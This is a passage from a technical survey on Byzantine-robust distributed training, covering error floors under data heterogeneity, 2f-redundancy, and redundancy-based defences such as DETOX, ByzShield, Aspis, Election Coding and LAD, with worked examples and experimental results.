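A similar example explains the breakdown point. Suppose six of ten workers have data with almost no information about $w$, so their losses are nearly flat and their gradients nearly zero. Two workers have a steep loss with its minimum at 0, two have a steep loss with its minimum at 100, and one of these pairs is Byzantine. The right model is close to either 0 or 100, and the server can't tell which. Moving the second minimum farther from 0 can make the possible error arbitrarily large. Whichever pair is Byzantine, two of the eight honest workers send some gradient $g$ and six send gradients near zero, so the mean is about $g/4$ and the variance is about $3g^2/16$, three times the square of the mean. The example therefore requires $B^2=3$, for which the breakdown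 point is 1/5, or two workers in ten.

The table shows how $B^2$ affects both the breakdown point and the factor that multiplies $G^2/8\mu$ in the lower bound.

| $B^2$ | Byzantine share must stay below | Factor with 10% Byzantine workers | Factor with 20% Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 0.5 | no guarantee |
| 8 | 10% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

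Gradient descent with a robust rule comes close to this limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that if $\kappa B^2 < 1$, its excess loss eventually falls to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)}.$$

With the smallest possible robustness coefficient, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, this is four times the lower bound, and the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ is equivalent to being below the breakdown point. The rules in use have larger proven coefficients. With ten Byzantine workers among 100, the smallest possible coefficient is 0.125, but the formulas that Gaucher and colleagues list give about 0.29 for their own rule, which is related to centred clipping, and 1.31 for the trimmed mean. Their rule therefore has a guarantee only for $B^2$ up to 3.5, while the theoretical limit is 8.

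Realistic values of $B^2$ are hard to determine. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues proved that $B^2$ need be no larger than $2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is 100 times $\mu$, this bound is 199, which gives a breakdown point of only 0.5%. This is a worst case, and the honest workers' gradients in a particular problem may be far more alike.

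### Noise and heterogeneity together

Allouah and colleagues assumed that workers compute exact gradients on their own data. Ruan and colleagues added mini-batch noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the average squared length of the true gradient then settles at

$$\frac{\kappa\,(G^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Momentum removes the noise term, $\sigma^2$, but leaves the heterogeneity term, $G^2$. Without momentum, heterogeneity also amplifies the effect of noise. For $\kappa=0.3$ and $B^2=2$, the denominator is 0.4, so noise adds 2.5 times as much error as it would with $B=0$.

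Ruan and colleagues proved that neither term can be improved if all one knows about a rule is its $\kappa$. Their proof uses a rule that makes the largest error its $\kappa$ permits and always pushes training in the same direction. The trimmed mean may do better than such a rule on real data, so this lower bound mainly limits what one can conclude from $\kappa$. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound is smaller for most rules, but it applies to any method the server might use.

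Gaucher and colleagues derived the floor in a simpler way. Combining the definition of $\kappa$ with the assumption about $G$ and $B$ gives, for the server's gradient $\tilde g$,

$$\|\tilde g-\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa G^2 + \kappa B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

The error therefore has a fixed part, $\kappa G^2$, and a part proportional to the squared norm of the true gradient. Far from the minimum, the fixed part hardly matters, and if $\kappa B^2<1$ the error is shorter than the true gradient, so the server still moves downhill. Near the minimum, the true gradient shrinks until the fixed part can cancel it, and progress stops at a floor. An existing theorem about inexact gradients gives the best possible floor, up to a constant. Gaucher and colleagues found this surprising because the theorem doesn't use information about which worker sent which gradient. With mini-batch noise, the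 server needs that information to reach the optimum.

Their accelerated methods reach the same floor. If $L$ is the largest curvature of the average loss, the number of rounds grows with $\sqrt{L/\mu}$ instead of $L/\mu$, so when $L/\mu = 100$ the factor is 10 instead of 100. But acceleration requires $\kappa B^2$ to be below about $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, or 0.1 in this case, so it tolerates fewer Byzantine workers.

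### When heterogeneity shrinks during training

These results take $G$ and $B$ as given. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, instead calculated how much honest gradients disagree when each worker fits a regression model to fresh data in every round. In linear regression, the disagreement has three parts:

- differences between the true parameters of the workers' data, which remain throughout training;
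- noise in the labels, which shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples per worker;
- a part that grows with the distance between the current model and the workers' true parameters, and also shrinks with the number of fresh examples.

The last part corresponds to $B^2$. Workers can therefore meet the condition $\kappa B^2<1$ by using larger batches, even if the server's rule has a large $\kappa$. The differences between the true parameters still leave an error floor.

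This is consistent with the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues. Toso and colleagues assume that every worker's inputs vary equally in all directions, which gives all the honest workers' losses the same curvature apart from sampling noise. The example with ten workers depended on a mixture of steep and flat losses, which this assumption rules out.

Training a partly separate model for each worker can remove the heterogeneity term. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the workers share a representation, the part of the model that turns inputs into features, and each worker fits its own final layer. The server aggregates only the updates to the shared part. If a single representation can fit every honest worker's data, these workers' gradients for it become more alike as training improves it, and the remaining error shrinks with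 more rounds and more data. The proof still requires a small enough $\kappa$ and assumes that each worker fits its final layer perfectly. Each worker ends up with a different model, so the lower bound for a single common model doesn't apply.

### When the error can be zero

*Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) proves that, for differentiable convex losses, a server training a single model can always find an exact minimum of the honest workers' total loss despite $f$ Byzantine workers if and only if the honest workers' losses have $2f$-redundancy. This property means that a model minimises the total loss of all honest workers exactly when it minimises the total loss of any $n-2f$ of them.

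The condition is strict because it requires the best common model to also be a best model for every honest worker individually. Swapping one worker in any group of $n-2f$ honest workers for another honest worker leaves the group's total gradient at the best common model at zero, so the two workers must have the same gradient there. This holds for every pair of honest workers, and all their gradients add up to zero, so each gradient is zero.

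The workers can still have different data. Suppose four workers, at most one of them Byzantine, are fitting two parameters, and each worker's data determine only one combination of them:

$$w_1=3,\qquad w_2=5,\qquad w_1+w_2=8,\qquad w_1+2w_2=13 .$$

Any two of these equations give $w_1=3$ and $w_2=5$, and $n-2f=2$. If one worker reports a false value, the server can identify it as in the code of Data and colleagues, whose example had the same four numbers.

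Now suppose the first two workers both report $w_1=3$, the third reports $w_2=5$ and the fourth reports $w_2=9$. Either the third or the fourth may be Byzantine, and the server cannot tell which from the reports. The general proof works the same way. If the reports of $n-2f$ honest workers are consistent with two models, and those of the other $f$ honest workers are consistent with only one, then the $f$ Byzantine workers can send reports consistent with only the other model, and the server cannot tell which group of $f$ is honest.

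In the code of Data and colleagues, the server creates this kind of overlap by mixing the data before handing them out, and DRACO creates it by copying them. If $2f+1$ workers compute each gradient, removing any $2f$ workers leaves at least one copy of every gradient, so the remaining $n-2f$ have everything needed for the correct step. Coded redundancy thus creates the overlap by how it assigns work, whereas robust aggregation needs the data to have it already. Gupta and Vaidya make a similar comparison with error-correcting codes, some of which turn a shorter message into $n$ symbols so that any $n-2f$ correct symbols are enough to recover it.

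Data from a common source provide this overlap. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that the property then holds trivially, and that it also holds for heterogeneous data if any $n-2f$ honest workers have enough information to solve the whole problem. With finite samples, the best models for different groups of workers usually differ slightly. Liu describes an approximate version for such cases, in which a parameter $\epsilon$ measures both how far the losses are from full redundancy and how close the server can get to a true minimum.

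Large neural networks can often fit all the training data, so the honest workers may well share a best model. This alone doesn't provide $2f$-redundancy, because many other models usually fit the data of $n-2f$ workers too, including some that fail on the remaining workers' data.

The algorithm in Gupta and Vaidya's proof is also impractical, because the server has to collect each worker's complete loss function and search for a set of $n-f$ workers in which every subset of $n-2f$ has a minimum at the same point. Robust gradient descent takes much less computation. It can also reach zero error when the honest workers have a common minimum, since $G=0$ in that case, but only if $\kappa B^2<1$.

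When the data aren't redundant, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee for non-negative losses. The server can find a model whose total loss over all but $f$ of the honest workers is at most the minimum total loss over all honest workers. The model may still be arbitrarily bad for the $f$ workers left out.

### Does the remaining error matter in practice?

The error can be small when workers have similar data and few of them are attackers. Yin and colleagues divided MNIST at random among the workers and had 5% of them train on false labels. In one test, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median. Ruan and colleagues, also on MNIST, gave 17 honest workers similar data but batches of one example. Robust rules did much worse than averaging when used without momentum, but about as well with it.

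When the data differed strongly, momentum had almost no effect and a gap remained, even though no worker was Byzantine. Ruan and colleagues cite a proof that every robust rule leaves some such gap, because a rule that can tolerate $f$ false vectors can't always return the plain average. The gap also persisted with four Byzantine workers and with a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

Allouah and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each worker held only one type of MNIST digit. They used ten honest workers and between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed the signs of their gradients. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, well below the classical limit of one half. This would match a $B^2$ of about 2, although another method might have succeeded.

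The theory can also be too pessimistic. In a regression test with 20 honest workers, the upper bound of Allouah and colleagues closely matched the shape of the measured error. But when more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, it predicted a higher loss than the untrained model's, an overestimate they attribute to loose constants in the proof. However, bounds on the training loss may miss some of the harm. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine failures hurt generalisation, a model's performance on new data, more than data poisoning does.

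Average results can also hide how unevenly the error affects workers. In the example with $a_i = 3, 0, -2$ and $-5$, the trimmed mean raises the average honest loss only from 4.25 to 5.14. The loss of the worker with $a_i=-5$ rises from 8 to 14.2, while the average loss of the other three falls from 3 to 2.1. If that worker is a hospital with unusual patients, the model gets worse for those patients, and an accuracy figure dominated by the other hospitals could improve.

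## What does voting before robust aggregation gain, and when does it fail?

DRACO needs $2f+1$ copies of each gradient because all $f$ Byzantine workers might be in the same group. This hardly ever happens if the Byzantine workers are spread among the groups at random, and a vote among three or five copies then usually gives the honest result. A few groups will still output false gradients, but a robust aggregation rule can handle those, and its error is smaller when fewer of its inputs are false. Rajput and colleagues built DETOX on this idea.

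### How DETOX works

1. Before training, the server randomly divides the $n$ workers into $n/r$ groups of $r$, where $r$ is odd. The groups stay the same for the whole run.
2. In each round, the server splits the mini-batch into $n/r$ parts and gives each group one part. Every member of a group computes the average gradient over the same examples.
3. The server takes a majority vote in each group. If no vector has a majority, the group's vote is the zero vector.
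4. The server randomly sorts the votes into buckets, averages each bucket and applies a robust rule, such as the geometric median, to the averages.

Suppose nine workers form three groups of three, the groups' true gradients are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two Byzantine workers send −100. If the Byzantine workers are in different groups, each is outvoted and the server receives all three true gradients. If both are in the third group, they win its vote and the server receives 0.9, 1.0 and −100. With one vote per bucket, the median is then 0.9 instead of 1.0.

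Voting first keeps most buckets free of false gradients. A false gradient that wins its vote still corrupts the average of its whole bucket, as in the bucketing of Karimireddy and colleagues.

### How many false votes get through

In a large cluster where a random tenth of the workers are Byzantine, a group of three has a Byzantine majority with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

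The robust rule therefore receives 2.8% false inputs instead of 10%. For groups of five, the same calculation gives 0.9%. The benefit shrinks as the Byzantine share approaches one half.

| Byzantine share of workers | False votes, $r=3$ | False votes, $r=5$ | False votes, $r=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Rajput and colleagues proved a general bound. If $\varepsilon = f/n$ is below 1/40 and $r$ is at least 5, the expected number of false votes is at most

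$$\frac{2f}{r}\,\bigl(40\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)^{(r-1)/2}.$$

The bound falls exponentially as $r$ grows, while the number of votes falls only in proportion to $1/r$. Redundancy that grows with the logarithm of $f$ is therefore enough to keep the number of false votes roughly constant. If $\varepsilon \le 1/80$ and $r \ge 3 + 2\log_2 f$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there are at most $1 + 2\log_2(1/\delta)$ false votes. For 100 Byzantine workers among 10,000, this means 17 copies instead of DRACO's 201, and at most 14 false votes with 99% probability.

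These constants make the bound very loose. For the same cluster with five copies, the bound on the average number of false votes is 6.3, but the exact calculation gives about 0.02. The bound also doesn't apply to a cluster with 10% Byzantine workers, although the table shows that voting helps there too.

With so few false votes left, the final error hardly depends on the Byzantine share. Rajput and colleagues show that DETOX with the geometric median has an error of at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/b}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the examples' gradients and $b$ is the number of examples in the mini-batch. Even without Byzantine workers, no rule can achieve an error below the order of $\sigma/\sqrt b$. But the proof needs $128\ln(1/\delta)$ buckets, or about 590 for $\delta = 0.01$. Each bucket contains at least one vote and each vote requires $r$ workers, so the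 guarantee applies only to clusters of well over a thousand machines.

### What the DETOX experiments showed

Rajput and colleagues tested a much smaller cluster, with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, and $r=3$. The attackers used *A Little Is Enough*, which keeps false gradients within the spread of the honest ones. The table gives test accuracy for two image classifiers, each trained with three robust aggregation rules.

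| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, after voting | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

Voting works well against this attack because the false gradients are hard to spot only among gradients computed from different data. When two honest workers have computed the same gradient, any difference from theirs exposes a false one. Against reversed gradients, which are easier to spot, the robust rules did well with or without voting.

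The improvement was also this large partly because the Byzantine workers were placed at random. When five Byzantine workers are placed at random in 15 groups of three, they all land in different groups about 60% of the time, and voting then removes every false gradient. On average, only 0.43 of the 15 votes are false. Each worker in DETOX also computed gradients on 96 examples per round, compared with 32 for the rules alone. Using the same extra computation for larger batches would have reduced the spread of the honest gradients and might have closed some of the gap.

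### When the attacker knows the groups

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy object that an attacker who knows the groups will choose where to place its Byzantine workers. Since $(r+1)/2$ false copies are enough to corrupt a group's vote, the attacker puts exactly that many workers in each group it targets and captures $\lfloor 2f/(r+1) \rfloor$ of the $n/r$ votes. With 15 workers in groups of three, two Byzantine workers capture one of the five votes, so 13% of the workers control 20% of the robust rule's inputs.

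Ignoring rounding, grouped voting multiplies the attacker's share by $2r/(r+1)$ in the worst case. This factor is 1.5 for three copies and 1.67 for five, so adding copies increases the attacker's worst-case share until $r$ reaches $2f+1$, when the attacker can no longer control any group's vote.

The same weakness appears in gradient coding for slow workers. *Approximate Gradient Coding via Sparse Random Graphs* (2017) shows that grouped copies give a small error when the slow workers are random but a large one when an adversary can slow down whole groups. Finding the worst set of workers takes little computation with grouped copies, but much more for assignments in general. *Gradient Coding via the Stochastic Block Model* (2018) looked for codes that exploit this difficulty. *Gradient Coding Based on Block Designs for Mitigating Adversarial Stragglers* (2019) instead used assignments that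 limit the damage even if the adversary has unlimited computing power.

Drawing new groups in every round would help only if the attacker had to choose which workers to control before the draw. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume an attacker that chooses them afterwards.

### Spreading tasks with Latin squares

ByzShield, their own scheme, keeps the vote but changes who votes together. It divides the mini-batch into more tasks than there are workers, and any two workers share at most one task. For 15 workers and three copies, it arranges 25 tasks in a five-by-five grid and uses three Latin squares, in which each number from 0 to 4 appears once in every row and column. The grid below lays the three squares on top of one another, so the first digit in each cell comes from the first square, the second digit from the second and the third digit from the third:

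$$
\begin{bmatrix}000&111&222&333&444\\123&234&340&401&012\\241&302&413&024&130\\314&420&031&142&203\\432&043&104&210&321\end{bmatrix}
$$

Each worker corresponds to one number in one square and computes the five tasks where that number appears. For example, the last task in the second row goes to worker 0 of the first square, worker 1 of the second and worker 2 of the third. Two workers from the same square never share a task, while two from different squares share exactly one. They share exactly one because the squares are orthogonal, meaning that each pair of numbers from two different squares occurs together in exactly one cell.

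Two Byzantine workers can therefore capture only one task (4% of the total) instead of a whole group (20%). Four Byzantine workers capture the most tasks when two come from one square and one comes from each of the others. This gives five pairs of workers from different squares, so they capture five tasks, or 20%.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy explain the advantage in terms of expander graphs, in which any small set of nodes has many different neighbours. Here the graph connects each worker to its tasks. Four Byzantine workers hold 20 copies between them, and capturing a task takes two. With grouped voting, they can concentrate those copies on ten tasks and capture all ten. With Latin squares, any four workers hold copies of at least 14 different tasks, so at most six copies are left over to form a majority. In general, the number of captured tasks is at most

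$$\frac{2f^2/r}{1+(r-1)f/n}.$$

This gives 6.96 for four Byzantine workers, and an exhaustive search confirmed that the true maximum is five. The numerator contains $f^2$ because captures require Byzantine workers to meet, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of such workers. The scheme is therefore very effective against a few attackers but loses its advantage as more are added.

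The table compares the shares of corrupted gradients for 15 workers. The worst-case figures come from Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy. The figures for random attackers come from counting the sets of three workers that have a Byzantine majority.

| Byzantine workers | No redundancy | Voting, random attackers | Grouped voting, worst case | ByzShield, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 3% | 20% | 4% |
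| 3 | 20% | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 34% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 45% | 60% | 56% |

When the Byzantine workers are chosen at random, grouped voting and ByzShield have the same average fraction of corrupted tasks, because three workers hold each task and any three workers are equally likely to include a Byzantine majority. A better assignment of tasks to workers therefore improves only the worst case.

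With six Byzantine workers, redundancy raises the share of gradients that attackers can corrupt in the worst case from 40% to 48% with ByzShield and to 60% with grouped voting. A median fails once more than half of its inputs are false, so grouped voting can fail with six Byzantine workers and ByzShield with seven, while the plain median still has an honest majority. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy also analysed clusters of 21, 25 and 35 workers. In all three, ByzShield stopped outperforming the scheme without redundancy when between a third and two-fifths of the workers were Byzantine.

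### ByzShield on CIFAR-10

In their main experiments, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each gradient, always choosing the Byzantine workers that could do the most damage. ByzShield applied the coordinate-wise median to the results of the votes. Against the *A Little Is Enough* attack with three or five Byzantine workers, it was on average at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the median alone or DETOX.

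With nine Byzantine workers sending reversed gradients, DETOX stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, because 60% of its votes were false. ByzShield still reached fairly high accuracy with 36% of its votes false. Even with three attackers, the plain median beat DETOX under this attack, as would be expected with 12% of the median's inputs corrupted and 20% of DETOX's votes false.

The share of corrupted inputs doesn't explain every result, because the robust rule and the noise in the honest votes also matter. Multi-Krum without redundancy did better than ByzShield against nine workers sending reversed gradients, although 36% of the inputs were false in both cases. In this cluster, a DETOX vote covers 150 examples and a ByzShield vote only 30, so ByzShield's honest votes differ more from one another, which makes an attack easier to hide.

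Grouping also leaves the robust rule with fewer inputs. Fifteen workers in groups of three produce five votes, too few for Bulyan to tolerate one false input. Multi-Krum, in the version used in these experiments, needs five inputs to tolerate one false input and seven to tolerate two.

### Detecting colluding workers

ByzShield uses the copies only for voting, but comparing them also shows which workers disagree. An honest worker can disagree only with Byzantine workers, so a worker that disagrees with more than $f$ others must be Byzantine. *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) uses this to exclude attackers before combining the gradients.

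Aspis assigns a separate task to every possible set of $r$ workers. With 15 workers and $r=3$, there are 455 tasks, each worker gets 91, and every pair of workers shares 13. The server builds a graph that connects two workers if they agree on all the tasks they share. The honest workers form a clique, meaning that they are all connected to one another. If the Byzantine workers falsify everything without coordinating, none of them is connected to an honest worker. The largest clique then contains exactly the honest workers, and the server ignores the rest. It loses only the tasks assigned entirely to Byzantine workers, which is 4 of 455 for $f=4$.

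Colluding workers can avoid detection by choosing $f$ honest victims and disagreeing only with them. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an example with seven workers, where workers 1, 2 and 3 are Byzantine. These three send false gradients only for tasks they share with workers 4, 5 and 6 or hold among themselves, and they always agree with worker 7. The graph then contains two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. The server can't determine which is honest, so it falls back on majority votes followed by a median.

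But this disguise limits the attack. The Byzantine workers can falsify only tasks whose holders all belong to the $2f$ attackers and victims, and they have a majority in exactly half of those. Konstantinidis and colleagues proved that no strategy can corrupt more than

$$\frac12\binom{2f}{r}$$

tasks. For 15 workers with three copies, this is 6% of the tasks with four Byzantine workers, 24% with six and 40% with seven, so even in the last case Aspis does better than no redundancy. The assignment accounts for only part of this improvement. Because Aspis uses every set of three workers, it makes no difference which workers are Byzantine, and without detection the worst case would equal the average for random attackers, 15% for four and 34% for six. The threat of detection does the rest.

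In a linear regression test with 15 workers, six of them Byzantine and sending reversed gradients, Aspis converged within 30 steps, while DETOX diverged in all 100 simulations. On CIFAR-10, against the *A Little Is Enough* attack with two or four Byzantine workers, Aspis was on average at least 35 percentage points more accurate than DETOX or the plain median. The detection step requires the server to recognise equal gradients, which wasn't difficult in practice because honest copies from different GPUs differed by less than one part in a million, while false copies typically differed by at least the length of the gradient.

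The main drawback of Aspis is its number of tasks, which requires a mini-batch of at least 455 examples. In the tests with *A Little Is Enough*, the mini-batch contained 14,560 examples, compared with 480 for the other methods. Since every method made 16 passes over the data, Aspis took only about 55 steps and the others more than 1,600. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute Aspis's weaker results against simple attacks to the large batches.

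The second scheme, Aspis+, needs only 35 tasks for 15 workers. Every pair of workers shares exactly one task, and the server reshuffles the workers in every round and records which workers have disagreed with each other. Suppose workers 1 and 2 of seven are Byzantine and send false gradients whenever they have a majority. They might outvote worker 3 in the first round, worker 7 in the second and worker 5 in the third. Each has then disagreed with three others. An honest worker can disagree with at most two, so the server excludes workers 1 and 2.

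In the experiments, Aspis+ found all the Byzantine workers within about five rounds. But the attackers were randomly chosen workers that stayed the same for 50 rounds and didn't try to limit how many others they disagreed with. A group that attacked only the same $f$ victims could stay below the threshold, though it would have to pass up many chances to cheat. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis+ for faulty machines and don't analyse its worst case.

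### Voting on gradient signs

DETOX and ByzShield need honest workers to return the same vector. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses redundancy without this requirement. It starts from signSGD with majority vote, in which each worker sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient and the server moves each parameter in the direction most workers favour. A message takes one bit per parameter instead of 32. A Byzantine worker can't gain influence by inflating its values, but it can still tip a close vote. If the correct signs from five workers are +, +, +, − and −, one worker that flips its plus to a minus changes the result.

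In Election Coding, each part of the data goes to several workers. For each parameter, a worker computes the sign of the gradient on each of its parts and sends the majority sign as a single bit. The server then takes the majority of the workers' bits. Sohn and colleagues compare the parts to voters and the workers to polling stations, where each voter may vote at more than one station. If a narrow majority of the parts have a plus sign, a clear majority of the workers will report a plus.

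One version of the code always recovers the sign that majority voting would give if every worker were honest. For five workers, one of them Byzantine, the first worker takes the first part of the data, the second takes parts two to four, and the other three take all five parts. Each honest worker sends the majority sign of its parts. If at least three parts have a plus sign, the last three workers should send a plus. At least one of the first two should as well, because they could both get a minus only if three parts had minus signs. Plus therefore still wins by at least three to two if the Byzantine worker flips its bit. Each part goes to 3.8 workers on average. DRACO recovers the exact gradient with three copies of each part, but its workers send full-precision vectors.

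The other version assigns each part to each worker at random with probability $p$. Sohn and colleagues proved that if $p$ is of the order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, the chance of a wrong sign goes to zero as the cluster grows, for any Byzantine share below one half. At moderate cluster sizes, this guarantee requires many copies of each part. In their example, an error rate below 1% with 20% Byzantine workers requires at least 40 workers, with about 24 copies of each part, compared with the 17 that DRACO would need.

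Far fewer copies were enough in the experiments. Sohn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while the Byzantine workers reversed their signs. With nine workers, three of them Byzantine, two copies on average were enough to reach 88% accuracy, which the uncoded vote never reached. With 15 workers, they also tried three copies with half-sized batches, so each worker did only 1.5 times the usual computation. Accuracy was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher than without coding. With six Byzantine workers among the 15, this setting also beat the coordinate-wise median of full gradients, which sends 32 times as much data. However, the smaller batches meant that each step used only half as many different examples.

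These experiments used a fairly mild attack, in which each Byzantine worker flips its own sign. Such a worker sometimes votes correctly, because its data point the wrong way. Colluding workers with full knowledge could always vote against the true sign, or target only the parameters where the vote is close. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) notes that earlier guarantees for the uncoded vote didn't cover such attackers, and proves a convergence bound that covers them. DETOX can also protect a sign vote. Against workers that always sent −1, Rajput and colleagues found that first voting within groups of three raised signSGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 78.8%, again with five Byzantine workers among 45.

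## Can a little redundancy make honest gradients agree more closely?

Voting and coding schemes use extra copies of gradients to expose false ones, while the newest hybrids use the extra computation to make honest gradients more alike. Each worker computes several gradients and sends only their average, and the server applies a robust rule to these averages, with no voting or decoding. Honest workers' averages differ less than their single gradients do, so the rule makes a smaller error.

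Suppose five workers share five gradients, 5, −3, 2, 0 and 1, whose mean is 1. The fifth worker is Byzantine and sends −100. If each worker sends one gradient, the server receives 5, −3, 2, 0 and −100, and the trimmed mean is −0.33. Now let each worker average three consecutive gradients, wrapping around at the end of the list. The honest workers send 1.33, −0.33, 1 and 2, and the trimmed mean is 0.67, which reduces the error from 1.33 to 0.33.

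Unlike the bucketing of Karimireddy and colleagues, averaging by the workers doesn't raise the Byzantine share, because a Byzantine worker corrupts only its own message. However, each worker must compute $r$ gradients instead of one.

### How LAD works

Li and colleagues call their version LAD. They divide the training data into $n$ subsets and give every worker a copy of all of them before training. An $n \times n$ task matrix has $r$ ones in each row, and each row is the previous one shifted by one place. For $n=5$ and $r=3$ it is

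$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1&1\\1&0&0&1&1\\1&1&0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends out the model and draws two independent random permutations. One assigns a row of the matrix to each worker, and the other decides which subset each column stands for.
2. Each worker computes the gradients on the $r$ subsets that its row marks.
3. Each honest worker sends the average of its $r$ gradients, a vector no longer than a single gradient.
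4. The server combines the $n$ messages with any rule that has a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$ and takes a step.

Some permutations of the subsets make the correct averages agree more closely than others. The five correct averages have a variance of 0.58 with the order 5, −3, 2, 0, 1, but 1.82 with the order −3, 0, 2, 5, 1. The mean variance over all orders is 1.13, compared with 6.8 for single gradients. Fresh permutations prevent a bad order from lasting and keep any worker from always computing on the same unusual data.

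The proof relies on the tasks being random for every honest worker, so it doesn't cover an attacker that sees the tasks before choosing which workers to corrupt. Such an attacker could corrupt the workers whose averages lie on one side of the mean.

### How far an honest message strays

Let $\bar g$ be the mean of all $n$ subset gradients, and let $\beta^2$ limit their average squared distance from it. Li and colleagues prove that an honest worker's message $m_j$ satisfies

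$$\mathbb{E}\,\|m_j-\bar g\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}\,\beta^2 .$$

Averaging $r$ independent random gradients would divide the variance by $r$. The factor $(n-r)/(n-1)$ appears because a worker never draws the same subset twice in a round, so its sample approaches the whole data set as $r$ grows.

| Gradients per worker ($r$), with $n=100$ | Bound on the expected squared deviation | Corresponding distance |
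|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\beta^2$ | $\beta$ |
| 5 | $0.19\,\beta^2$ | $0.44\,\beta$ |
| 20 | $0.04\,\beta^2$ | $0.20\,\beta$ |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first few extra gradients help most. At $r=n$, every honest worker sends $\bar g$, so any rule with a finite $\kappa$ returns it and the error floor vanishes. But every worker then processes all the data.

DRACO recovers the exact sum at $r=2f+1$, which is 41 for 20 Byzantine workers. LAD's honest messages still differ at that $r$, so LAD saves computation over DRACO only when $r$ is smaller. At any $r$, however, LAD has the practical advantage of tolerating tiny rounding differences between honest workers, because it never tests whether two messages are equal.

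The cyclic pattern is less important than the method's full name, cyclic gradient coding-based distributed training, suggests. The bound on a single message holds for any $r$ randomly chosen subsets. The matrix affects how close the average of all honest messages is to $\bar g$, and the proof shows that the bound on this expected distance is lowest whenever every subset has the same number of copies. Both the cyclic matrix and DRACO's groups meet this condition.

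### The claim that three gradients are enough

In the convergence theorem, the main term of the error floor shrinks only with the square root of the expected squared deviation. Going from $r=1$ to $r=20$ therefore divides this term by about 5, although the squared deviation falls by a factor of 25. This seems to be a weakness of the proof, because a different value for one free constant gives a lower floor whose main term is proportional to the squared deviation.

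Li and colleagues also compare their floor with the one Allouah and colleagues proved for robust aggregation without redundancy. For 100 workers, 35 of them Byzantine, and $\kappa=1.5$, they conclude that LAD has the lower error when $r$ is at least 3. The comparison doesn't establish which method has the lower error, because it uses upper bounds with their constants left out. At $r=1$, LAD is robust aggregation without redundancy, yet the formula for LAD gives $2.55\,\beta^2$ and the other gives $1.5\,\beta^2$. The theorem's condition also fails at $r=3$ in this example and holds only when $r$ is at least 4.

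The two floors also refer to different losses. The one without redundancy concerns the average loss on the honest workers' own data, while LAD's concerns the loss on the whole data set. None of this means that $r=3$ is too few, and the real error may well start falling at $r=2$.

### The regression experiment

Li and colleagues tested LAD on linear regression with 100 parameters and 100 training examples, one per subset. They generated each example's label from a different set of true parameters, whose variance grew from the first example to the last. Of the 100 workers, 20 were Byzantine and sent their correct message multiplied by −2. The server used the trimmed mean, either alone or after nearest-neighbour mixing.

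Plain averaging did much worse than the other methods. LAD reached a lower training loss than the same robust rule without redundancy, and the gap widened as $r$ grew. Mixing improved the results further. DRACO did best, as expected, but with $r=20$ LAD came very close while each worker computed about half as many gradients. In a second test with $r=10$, LAD's advantage was larger when the examples differed more.

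This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small convex problem with one simple attack. An attacker who hides false gradients within the spread of honest ones would test the idea more directly, because LAD works by narrowing that spread.

The trimmed mean's setting also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Li and colleagues set its parameter to 0.1, which, under the definition they cite from Yin and colleagues, means dropping the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of values. With 20% of the workers Byzantine, up to half of the false values can survive if they all lie on the same side. LAD and the baseline used the same setting, but redundancy might have helped less if the trimmed mean had been set correctly.

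### Other ways to spend the computation

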